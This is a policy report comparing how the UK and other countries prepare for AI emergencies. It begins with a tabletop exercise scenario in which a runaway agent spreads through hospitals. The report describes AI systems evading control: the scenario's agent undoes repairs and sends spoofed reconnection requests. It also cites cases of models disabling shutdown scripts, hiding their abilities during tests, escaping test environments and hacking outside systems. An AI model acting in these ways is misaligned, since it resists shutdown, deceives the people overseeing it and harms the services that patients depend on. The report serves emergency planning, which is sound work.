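| 11:00 | The NCSC traces some activity to rented cloud computers | Whether to close a few accounts or a whole cloud region | Officials request the larger shutdown without asking what else it would break |
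| 12:00 | The supplier shuts down the agent | What to tell the public | A minister announces that the problem is over |
| 13:00 | Something is reversing the engineers' repairs | Whether to pause repairs and isolate systems first | Engineers repeat the same repair and hope it will hold |
| 14:00 | Ministers meet; 30 trusts still show no symptoms | Whether to disconnect those trusts as a precaution | Ministers ask for more information without setting a deadline |
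| 15:00 | Hospitals receive convincing messages from the supplier's address asking them to reconnect | How to check that an instruction is genuine | A trust reconnects without telephoning anyone |
| 16:00 | A false list of closed emergency departments spreads online | Who publishes the correct list | Departments give different figures |
| 17:00 | Specialists can't say how many copies remain | Who can order a disconnection overnight | Everyone waits for the next morning's meeting |

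At 09:00 the players don't know whether they have an attacker, a faulty product or an agent out of control, but in each case they should limit the supplier's access and warn its other customers. If the AI developer is in San Francisco, it is 01:00 there, so players should dial the emergency number they have for the company rather than just say they would. If nobody answers, they have learned with little effort that the number may not work in a real emergency.

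The 14:00 decision is the hardest. If one in ten of the 30 apparently healthy trusts has a hidden copy, disconnecting all of them would disrupt 27 clean trusts to protect three. That might still be right if those three could reinfect the others. A good adviser would offer ministers a middle option, such as cutting the trusts' outside connections while leaving their internal systems running. The hospital players could then explain what would stop working, since officials in Whitehall may not know.

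The agent sends the messages at 15:00 because it is still trying to finish its updates and needs the hospitals online. Some agents in the 2026 incidents also tried to get people to act for them. The best defence is for hospitals and the supplier to agree beforehand that staff will confirm any request to reconnect by calling a known number.

After the first day, the facilitator should move the players to day eight, when normal health services have resumed but specialists are still finding copies. If the players close COBR, they should say what would make them reopen it and who would be watching for it. On day 12, they learn that responders have found the last known copy, and they must decide how long to keep looking for others. Staff still need weeks to check the records.

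Observers should time how long the players take to notice that the affected hospitals share a supplier, to reach an engineer at the AI developer, and to close the first cloud account. These times are more useful than the players' assessments of their own performance, which are usually generous. The organisers can also rerun the exercise with an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off.

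Each failure then needs an owner and a deadline. If it took three hours to reach the developer, for example, the Cabinet Office might arrange a new contact within a month and test it one night without warning. The organisers should use different staff to repeat the parts that went badly, since those on duty in a real emergency may not have taken part in the first exercise.

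## What listing did for pandemics, severe weather and cyber attack

Long before Covid-19, pandemic influenza had most of what AI still lacks in the UK's public risk documents: an entry at the top of the register, a detailed scenario, a lead department, a national strategy and a major exercise. This preparation produced a stockpile of protective equipment and a draft law. But by June 2020 officials had acted fully on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, and the country had entered the pandemic without a system for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

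### A top risk with the wrong scenario

An influenza pandemic had been the register's highest non-malicious risk since 2008, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). All 38 local resilience forums in England had listed it as a significant risk, though only 17 had listed new infectious diseases. In 2020 the Cabinet Office told a House of Lords committee that many countries had adopted the UK's method.

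*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), compares the classified assessment's two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000. The other scenario, a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, affected 2,000 people and killed 200. The assessment did not cover a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza.

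The influenza scenario was more than severe enough. Covid-19 contributed to about 225,000 deaths in the UK by June 2023, far fewer than the 820,000 the scenario assumed, although lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down. The scenario's deaths were 2.5 per cent of its 32.8 million cases, which is the death rate the 2011 strategy assumed if there was no effective treatment. Officials treated these deaths as something to cope with, so they thought much more about hospital beds and mortuaries than about how to stop the disease from spreading.

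An AI scenario could lead to the same mistake. In the model entry earlier, responders take 12 days to find the last known copy of an AI agent. A hospital could use that figure to plan how long to rely on paper records, but somebody also needs to ask what would shorten the search to two days.

The SARS-like scenario had a different weakness. Between 2008 and 2019, the government's risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for that plan but received only two interim plans by health agencies, one from 2003 and one from 2014, the second of which was for the agency's internal use. Hallett concluded that the references to a national plan appeared to be "a false assurance". An official statement that a plan exists is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, unless someone outside the department has read the plan.

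The government did have an influenza strategy, but never updated it after 2011. In November 2018 and again a year later, officials noted that it needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind. Hallett approved of its aims, which included a proportionate response and attention to the economy, but criticised it for neglecting prevention and for focusing on one type of pandemic. The government effectively abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary at the time, later called it "woefully inadequate". Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, suggested to the Inquiry that such documents should carry an expiry date, which would be a simple precaution for an AI plan as well.

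### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved nations, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. The exercise included four simulated COBR meetings, set in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

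The exercise report found that the UK's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The health service, social care and the bodies that manage excess deaths couldn't expand quickly enough. Hospitals proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of support. Some participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the plans.

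In February 2017, ministers discussed pandemic influenza and agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for several types of pandemic and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the following month, but the board's work plan included none of these ideas. The ministerial sub-committee that had asked for the board never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, although it had expected to finish its work by early 2018.

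In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete for the UK as a whole. In Scotland, eight were incomplete when the pandemic arrived. These counts give every lesson equal weight, but Scotland's unfinished work included fitting protective masks properly and expanding social care, both of which mattered a great deal in 2020.

Hancock told the Inquiry that the board had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the head of the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat had warned in August 2017 that the health department was not committing enough resources. Knowing who is in charge of a problem may reassure a minister long before anyone has fixed it.

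#### Why the work stopped

The government moved many of the people who might have finished the work to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time equivalent staff to no-deal planning. The planning also had some benefits. Ministers told the Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy to the pandemic, and departments had learned more about supply chains for medicines.

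But the no-deal work is only part of the explanation, because Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Many of the problems were much older than Cygnus. In June 2003 an exercise called Shipshape drew attention to problems with contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Officials raised some of the same problems in one exercise after another for more than a decade.

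Too few people knew about the results of Cygnus. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales took part, and the Local Government Association saw the report only after another organisation brought legal proceedings in 2020. It did not learn of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus MERS, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said councils would have changed their planning if they had known about issues such as quarantine. Hospitals and IT suppliers would be in a similar position if the government held an AI exercise and did not share the lessons.

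Hallett thought the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on all its past exercises. That is plausible, but completing the Cygnus lessons alone would not have been enough. Cygnus began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, so participants never had to try to contain the disease. No exercise in any of the four nations tested a lockdown, mass contact tracing or mass testing.

### What the preparation did supply

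Some of the work on influenza was useful against Covid-19. The government used its stockpile of protective equipment, and it based the Coronavirus Act on a Pandemic Influenza Bill that officials had drafted after Cygnus. It had also revised its pandemic plans after Winter Willow, a large exercise in 2007.

The next table compares these successes with work that officials left unfinished or never started. The third column is an interpretation of why the outcomes differed.

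| Preparation | State in early 2020 | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Draft bill ready | Drafting by officials |
| Protective equipment | Stockpiled for influenza | Purchase, storage and delivery |
| Managing excess deaths | Some work finished | Agreement between national and local bodies |
| Extra capacity in health and social care | Planning unfinished | Staff and beds that busy services could not spare |
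| Large-scale testing and tracing | Never exercised | Laboratories and trained people, maintained for years |
| Support for jobs and schooling | No detailed plans | Work by departments that did not own the risk |

Officials were much better at preparing things they could write or buy once than at paying for spare capacity every year or persuading other departments to plan. Even the stockpile had problems. Hancock said it was hard to get supplies out of it quickly. Sir Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, said some places ran out of protective equipment, though the country as a whole never did.

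If AI follows the same pattern, the government is more likely to produce draft regulations and a list of company contacts than a permanent team that can trace a runaway agent. The draft regulations and contact list would still be useful.

Having a plan also did not mean that the plan was adequate. In February and March 2020 a cross-government group reviewed pandemic plans and judged that 82 per cent could not meet the demands of a real incident. Only nine of 76 plans mostly or fully considered what to do if a supplier or delivery partner failed. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no remit to formally check other departments' plans, though its officials said they put pressure on departments that handled risks badly.

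### What the government has changed

#### The 2021 Lords inquiry and the risk assessment

In 2021 a House of Lords committee held a special inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for risks. The UK Government says the inquiry informed its review of the NSRA, the most substantial since the assessment began. Officials lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards, broadened the pandemic scenario, and updated the measure for disruption to education. They also began to score the effect of each emergency on the government's own ability to deliver services.

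These changes should produce better scenarios. They also show that outside criticism can improve the register within about two years. But in 2023 Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, still called the system deficient on long-term risks. Hallett also found much less progress on capabilities. The Inquiry criticised the government's 2022 Resilience Framework for vague promises with deadlines as late as 2030. Roger Hargreaves, then director of the COBR Unit, told the Inquiry that there was no new money for the framework and "there might be less money".

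Hallett proposed that officials first use a scenario to decide which capabilities they needed, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities they had. A country that can test and trace at scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus. By July 2025 the UK Government had begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would assess capabilities alongside impact, much as the Academy had suggested.

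#### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus in 2025 corrected several weaknesses of Cygnus. Its scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

| | Cygnus | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | A new enterovirus |
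| Stages covered | The seventh week | Emergence, containment and mitigation, with recovery to follow |
| Timing | Three days in October 2016 | 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 |
| Participants | More than 950 | Thousands |
| Use of the findings | Most lessons incomplete after more than three years | Early findings used in a new strategy within five months |

The choice of disease is encouraging because the organisers avoided both influenza and a repeat of Covid-19. Participants also had to try to contain the outbreak. The government expects the lessons to apply to other diseases and routes of transmission, but one exercise can't establish that.

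In January 2026 Baroness Anderson told the Lords that the government would rehearse the recovery phase of Pegasus that summer and report on the whole exercise in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied that a report on a large national exercise could take up to 12 months. On its timetable, the full Pegasus report would come more than a year after the last core day. Using the early findings in the meantime makes the delay less harmful, but local planners who were not involved still have to wait for the details.

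#### The 2026 pandemic strategy

The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026, about five months later than planned. It is meant to improve the country's capabilities by 2030. The government says the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out who would do what.

The response plan is separate from the strategy. In *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, Marsh told the board of NHS England before the exercise that the health department was leading work on the plan. The department had expected to finish a plan for respiratory diseases in summer 2025 and then adapt it for other routes of transmission. Keeping the two documents separate is sensible, but it makes a new strategy, for pandemics or for AI, weak evidence that anybody knows what to do on the first day of an emergency.

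The strategy is also funded. A ministerial statement of 25 March, carried by Parallel Parliament (2026), refers to around £1 billion for health protection in the current spending review period. By July 2021 the estimated lifetime cost of the government's Covid-19 measures was £370 billion. The 2026 register puts the chance of a severe pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent. If the next one cost as much, the £1 billion would need to cut that cost by about 5 per cent at the lower probability, or 1 per cent at the higher, to pay for itself over those five years. This calculation ignores the lives saved and the fact that health protection covers more than pandemics.

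### Severe weather and cyber attack

Officials get much more practice with severe weather. The 2023 register has seven entries for storms, heat, cold, drought and three kinds of flooding, and some of these happen in most years. According to the Cabinet Office, storms Chandra, Goretti and Ingrid caused severe disruption and widespread utility failures in January 2026. On 8 January it sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. It also activated its Severe Weather Resilience Network for hot periods in June, July and August 2025.

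Frequent severe weather has helped to build an alert system that is useful for other emergencies. At launch, the government planned to use the system first for severe weather and floods, and later perhaps for fires or public health. Every storm that triggers an alert also tests the system, and the cost is easier to defend because nobody disputes that storms are real.

Practice doesn't guarantee a good result, as the utility failures show, and a review of the response to Storm Goretti has since begun. But plans for ordinary storms are better tested than plans for severe space weather, which the National Audit Office found few sectors had tested thoroughly. Responders use many of their storm plans every winter, even without organised exercises, while a severe solar storm may not arrive for decades.

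Cyber attacks are frequent too, and the 2023 register has eight entries for them, covering targets from gas supplies to retail banks. Yet many organisations still have the old weaknesses that the National Cyber Security Centre complained about in November 2026. One reason may be that everyone in a storm's path can see it, whereas a company's competitors may learn little from a cyber attack on it. Attackers, unlike storms, also adapt when defences improve.

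The government is still working out how to measure readiness for cyber attacks. It planned to pilot a Cyber Resilience Index in 2026, building on existing measures to give a fuller picture of critical infrastructure. In June it published a four-year plan for cyber security in the energy sector, drawn up with the regulator, the system operator and the NCSC. These steps are reasonable, but they came years after cyber attacks had risk register entries and lead departments. AI agents would add to this unfinished work because they could damage many of the same systems.

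### Which features went with readiness

Influenza had a high rank, a severe scenario, a named owner, a strategy and a major exercise, so these features were not enough. Four others look more promising, though the evidence for each is mixed.

Funding is the factor most directly linked to readiness. The government had protective equipment in 2020, and has flood defences, because it paid for them. By contrast, between 2009 and January 2020 it committed only about £3.8 million to "hibernated" pandemic studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. For AI, the £115 million committed to biosecurity and AI incident response is therefore a more encouraging sign than another mention in the register would be.

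Legal duties ensured that people recorded risks. Local responders have civil protection duties under the Civil Contingencies Act, and every English forum had influenza in its risk register, but this did not ensure that they could respond to a pandemic. Hallett also noted that the government's 2022 framework did not commit it to any significant change in its own legal duties. A duty to report AI incidents or to test a shutdown procedure would probably achieve more than a duty to assess the risk, because an inspector could check whether someone had filed the report or run the test.

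Repeated events help when they are serious enough to reveal weaknesses. But the swine flu pandemic of 2009 to 2010 was mild, many of the stockpiles were not needed, and Hallett thought it lulled governments into "a false sense of security". Some of the AI incidents of 2026 did no harm, and officials might similarly conclude that existing safeguards work. Dame Deirdre Hine's review of swine flu avoided that mistake by considering a more severe pandemic, which it concluded would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Investigators of AI near misses could likewise consider what would have happened if the agent had reached a hospital.

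The main argument for audit is what happened without it. Nobody outside the responsible departments had to confirm that pandemic plans worked, and the review that found most of them inadequate came when the virus was already spreading. The same review in 2018 would have given officials two years to improve the plans. But an audit only finds problems, and Exercise Cygnus had already found many of them in 2016. Ministers still had to keep asking whether anyone had fixed them.

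These conclusions rest on very few cases. Investigators examined the pandemic record because it had gone badly, and emergencies prevented by good planning do not get public inquiries. There is also no comparison with a similar risk left off the register, so the influenza entry may have done more good than the Inquiry's findings suggest. Many other countries had also prepared mainly for influenza, which makes it harder to blame the failure on the British system in particular.

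The features also tend to occur together. Floods happen often, so voters notice them, ministers pay for defences and auditors examine the spending. It is hard to say which of these makes the difference, or whether any of them would work alone for a risk like loss of control of AI. Hindsight is another problem, because the correct warnings are now much easier to pick out from all the others officials received.

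The comparison within the influenza programme is somewhat more reliable. The draft bill and the plans for extra hospital capacity came from the same entry, the same lead department and the same exercise, so the listing can't explain why officials finished the bill but not the plans. The bill was much cheaper and needed no ongoing staffing.

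## How other countries list AI risk

China has published more on preparing for AI emergencies than the United States, Australia or Ireland. Since February 2025 its national emergency plan has required officials to monitor AI security, and a standards committee has issued guidelines on responding to incidents at AI services. However, the published plan does not list AI as a type of emergency or name an agency to lead on it. The US government had experts assess AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, but in June 2026 it was still describing its national risk register as a future project.

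### Registers, long-term surveys and technical guidance

Governments discuss AI risk in several kinds of document, and comparing one kind with another can mislead. A register like the UK's covers emergencies that could happen within a few years, so that planners can prepare for them. A survey of long-term risks may look decades ahead and is mainly useful for strategy and research. Regulators also write technical guidance for people who build or run AI systems. This guidance can describe a danger in detail but include no actions for hospitals or fire services.

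A risk's likelihood score depends heavily on the period a document covers. Suppose experts thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years, the period used in the US assessment. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance within five years would be about 0.17 per cent, which gets the lowest likelihood score in the UK register. A 10 per cent chance over 30 years would be about 1.7 per cent over five years, which gets a score of 3. If the risk grew over time, the five-year figures would be even lower. An expert could therefore think AI was one of the greatest dangers of the next few decades and still give it a low likelihood score in a register.

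Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) uses the word for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold chosen to match the top level of China's disaster relief plan and a Californian law. In the UK register, an event is "catastrophic" if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or costs tens of billions of pounds. An AI incident that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under the paper's definition, but its death toll would count only as "moderate" in the UK.

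### China

#### One item on a monitoring list

In February 2025, the CPC Central Committee and State Council revised China's *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (National Overall Emergency Response Plan), replacing arrangements from 2005. The published text mentions AI once, where it requires local authorities and government departments to improve their monitoring of a long list of subjects, ending with unusual financial activity, network data security and AI security. These bodies are supposed to look for early signs of an emergency, share what they find and suggest warnings or countermeasures.

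This duty is real but limited. The same list includes grassland, traffic conditions and the movement of people, which are things to monitor, not emergencies in themselves. The plan defines emergencies separately, under four headings: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as terrorism. Cyber security, data security and information security incidents come under accidents. AI is not listed under any heading, but the examples are not exhaustive, so officials could still treat an AI incident as an emergency.

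The plan's text supports only the claim that the leadership wants every level of government to watch for trouble involving AI. Zhang and colleagues go further and consider the list a sign that the authorities are taking catastrophic AI risks seriously, because AI appears near earthquakes and infectious diseases. They may be right about official thinking, because other Chinese documents discuss catastrophic risks directly. An article in The Strategist went further still and called China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

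#### Who would take charge

Under the plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, co-ordinates the response to cyber, data and information security emergencies. The CAC would therefore probably lead if an AI agent broke into hospital networks. If an AI system gave doctors dangerous advice, the National Health Commission might lead instead, because it is responsible for health emergencies.

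The CAC would have an advantage over most of the UK departments that would deal with the effects of an AI emergency, because it also regulates public AI services. Providers of these services must register many of their models and pass a security assessment before release. The CAC should therefore already know whom to call at the main Chinese AI companies, and it has some power over them.

The rules assign command largely by location, which works better for floods than for AI incidents. In principle, the province where a major emergency happens runs the response, and cities and counties handle smaller ones. If an emergency crosses a boundary, the areas involved respond together or the authority above them takes over. But an AI agent might disrupt hospitals in three provinces while running in a data centre in a fourth. The central leadership can set up a new national command body for such a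 case, but it would first have to realise that the problems in different provinces had the same cause.

Two other rules would be useful in an AI emergency:

- Officials must immediately report anything that could develop into a major emergency, even if it is still too small to qualify as one.
- For extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, authorities should be quick to raise the level of the response.

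Both rules allow officials to overreact to ambiguous early signs. But the duty to monitor AI security doesn't include a way for a county official to tell a runaway agent from a software fault.

The plan also requires the bodies that write emergency plans to rehearse them regularly, and holds officials accountable if they don't. After the most serious emergencies, central investigators must examine the causes and the response, and publish their findings in line with the relevant rules. However, the rehearsal duty covers AI only if an agency has written a plan for AI emergencies.

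#### Guidelines for AI services

The nearest thing to such a plan is a set of guidelines that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI services (systems that produce text, images or other content). According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guidelines divide incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyber attacks. Companies rank an incident's severity partly by the importance of the services and data affected and by the size of business losses.

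The committee took the ten categories from an existing standard, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and set four levels of severity. It also used the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

1. In prevention and preparedness, a company invests in its response before anything goes wrong.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it automatically checks what goes into and comes out of its models.
3. In response and rescue, it acts quickly to deal with the incident.
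4. In recovery and reconstruction, it assesses how well it responded.

These guidelines are more practical than anything about AI in the UK's public risk documents. A company that had followed all of them would at least know what normal activity looked like and who was on duty. But they are written for the provider of the AI service, and a hospital that has to disconnect the service and go back to paper needs a different plan.

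They also have little to do with loss of control. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* credited the committee with creating "procedural and institutional foundations" but noted that it referred only briefly to risks from the most advanced systems. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly targeted harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for a catastrophe were underdeveloped.

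Zhang and colleagues propose making frontier safety policies compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made related pledges to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of measure to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. That is a reasonable priority for regulators, but emergency planners have to prepare for incidents that preventive measures fail to stop.

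TC260 published a draft of the guidelines in December 2024, two months before the national plan came out, so the plan's mention of AI can't have started this work. That mention and President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI may each have given the work more authority.

#### Loss of control in the safety framework

China's fullest public account of loss of control is in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. In the first edition, from September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the second edition, a year later, added that AI might first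 make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The second edition also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

Both descriptions concern a distant and extreme event. The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much closer to the events of summer 2026. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to get a better score. It concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt an AI system and to trust safety tests.

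In its section on cyber security, TC260 also describes an agent that has a legitimate task but goes beyond its rules and starts attacking other systems. The committee thinks a serious case could cause a large cyber emergency without warning. This is very similar to the model scenario of an agent that spreads through hospitals to finish installing updates. The description gives no number of victims and no duration, so a hospital could not use it to decide how many days of paper forms to keep.

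The framework also has assessors grade risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Unlike the UK method, this does not require them to guess the yearly chance of something that has never happened. An agent that manages patient records for a whole province could get a high grade because of that role alone. But a minister can't compare the grade with the risk of a flood or a pandemic when deciding what to fund.

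TC260 has revised the framework every September, far more often than the UK plans to update its CRA, so it can add new kinds of incident quickly. But Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier editions as non-binding guidance, and the 2026 edition still refers to a system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response for AI as something to be built. The committee also wants research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it doesn't think anyone has adequate rules yet.

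#### Agents and open models

China has started to write more specific rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

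In an emergency, responders would most need developers to be able to find and block their own AI agents. If a developer really could do this, the agency in charge would have somebody to call. The duty to have these abilities is less useful for open-weight models, because developers can't switch off other people's copies. Chinese companies have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

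There is also no reason to think that Chinese models are easier to contain. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Open models can also help responders. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, said it used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted US models were less useful for the forensic work. An investigator whose AI tool refuses to examine attack code could lose hours. Any government can prepare cheaply by deciding in advance which models its investigators may use and testing them on old incidents.

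Chinese leaders have continued to discuss AI risk. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". In September the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced US models could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chen's concern was foreign technology, which requires different preparation from an accident involving a Chinese company's AI agent.

It is less clear how far the rest of China's emergency system covers AI risk. In June 2026 the State Council released a plan to modernise that system by 2030. According to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), its tasks concern workplace safety and disaster prevention, mitigation and relief. These are traditional concerns, so most of the work on AI emergencies may remain with the internet regulator and the standards committee.

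### The United States

#### The 2024 assessment

The US approached AI through long-term catastrophic risk. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to co-ordinate an assessment (RAND, 2024). The assessment had to cover events over the next 30 years that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction.

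The government asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs, to do the analysis. The centre's summary under a Spanish title, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, lists AI as one of six threats and hazards covered, along with others such as asteroid and comet impacts. The UK, by contrast, has not given AI its own entry among its acute risks.

The researchers considered how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the disruption of governments, economies and critical infrastructure. Similarly, the UK requires departments to consider how AI affects the emergencies they are already responsible for. The researchers also examined "global human disempowerment", which is closer to a severe loss of control. They discussed how hard it can be to detect and correct an AI system's errors, how the risk might change over the next decade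 and what people had done or could do to manage it.

This work could help a government decide what research to fund or which treaties to seek, but it is harder to use for emergency planning because the Act set a threshold of harm to civilisation worldwide. An AI agent that disrupted hospitals across one country for a week would fall far short of that threshold.

#### The missing national risk register

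In March 2025, the White House ordered officials to produce a National Risk Register within 240 days. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, were to develop it with the heads of other agencies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the register would identify, describe and measure risks to critical infrastructure and related systems.

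The deadline fell in mid-November 2025. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy*, published in June 2026, still described putting the register into effect as a future step. Officials may have finished a version without publishing it, but there was no public US entry on AI to compare with those of other countries.

The focus on infrastructure could affect how the register treats AI. Officials who start with the power grid would naturally ask whether attackers could use AI against it. They might be slower to consider an AI agent that begins in an ordinary software company and reaches the grid only later.

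#### Realistic scenarios and the all-hazards approach

Two ideas in the strategy matter more for AI than its few references to the technology. The first is that the government should assess risk realistically and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Many officials would include loss of control over AI among these, especially in its most extreme form. But the strategy came out a month before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. A less severe scenario based on that incident would be much harder to dismiss as fantasy.

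The instruction is also sensible up to a point, since a scenario should have some basis in evidence. But the government will need a way to tell a poorly supported scenario from one that has no precedent.

The second idea is that the "all-hazards" approach to emergencies, which resembles the UK's planning for common consequences, "has reached the limit of its utility". The White House wants to choose specific investments based on risk and measure their results.

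The UK has no published acute entry for AI, but its hospitals can still use plans written for other causes. If the US cut back general preparation and also left AI out of its register, it would have no specific plan for AI and little general preparation to rely on. If officials did include AI, the new approach could help, because the risk would have a claim to funding that it might never get under a general plan.

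The strategy also gives states and local communities more responsibility and reserves federal help for events they can't manage alone. An AI agent spreading between hospitals in several states would probably qualify, but it would be hard to recognize as a national event early on, when each state saw only a few faults in its own hospitals.

The strategy mentions AI only as something useful. The government wants to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure and use trustworthy American AI to improve resilience. Two years earlier, the assessment had listed AI as one of six possible catastrophes. A new president took office between the two documents, so the change may reflect politics more than new evidence about the risk. The change shows that a government can identify a danger in a careful survey and still leave it out of its next emergency strategy.

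#### A cyber exercise on AI

In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure, held its first exercise on responding to an AI incident. Jen Easterly, its director at the time, told SecurityWeek that the agency wanted to build on the effort "to help organizations secure their AI systems".

That aim suggests an exercise about protecting AI from attackers. Some of the practice would also help with a loss of control, since in both cases a company has to decide when to call the government and what to share. But if the AI system is causing the damage, participants have to stop the system they would normally defend. CISA held the exercise without waiting for a national register, and other governments could do the same.

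### Reporting rules in the European Union and two US states

Some governments have dealt with severe AI risks mainly by putting duties on developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, covers four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; sophisticated cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. The EU has therefore named loss of control in an official document with a legal purpose, though it is not a list of emergencies.

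The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models must meet the obligations in the EU's AI Act and can use the code to show that they do. Those that don't sign must show it another way. Under the code, companies define levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might pass the highest level. Emergency planners rarely get this kind of warning about a new technology, and it would be very useful to them if regulators passed it on.

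California and New York have passed similar laws. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
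| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cyber security breach | 5 days |

These deadlines seem designed for regulators. In the model scenario, the agent's copies are reversing repairs by Monday afternoon. A developer that took the full five days to report a serious breach might not tell the authorities until Saturday. Even a report made at the 24-hour limit would come too late to help on the first day, though many companies would presumably call sooner.

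Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which might encourage companies to report early. Without this rule, a company's lawyers may want to know exactly what happened before they let anyone contact a government, and finding out could take days.

### Australia

Australia had no national risk assessment of its own in September 2025, according to researchers writing in The Strategist about their survey of AI experts. Partly for that reason, they used the UK's scoring method. They also had no official Australian scores for other national threats to compare with their AI results.

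The same researchers found that sector regulators had most AI risks under control. For example, the medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But they thought nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, which can appear in any sector. The UK's list of lead departments has much the same gap.

They also pointed to a weakness in the law that protects critical infrastructure. The law covered AI infrastructure only if it served the government or other critical infrastructure. A data centre that ran AI agents for ordinary businesses could therefore fall outside it, even if one of those agents later got into a hospital's systems. They wanted the government to extend the law to all AI infrastructure as the country came to depend on it.

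The later breach of Medicare's systems by OpenAI's agents suggests that the researchers were right to worry about an AI system getting into a public service, though it doesn't show that a national assessment would have prevented the breach.

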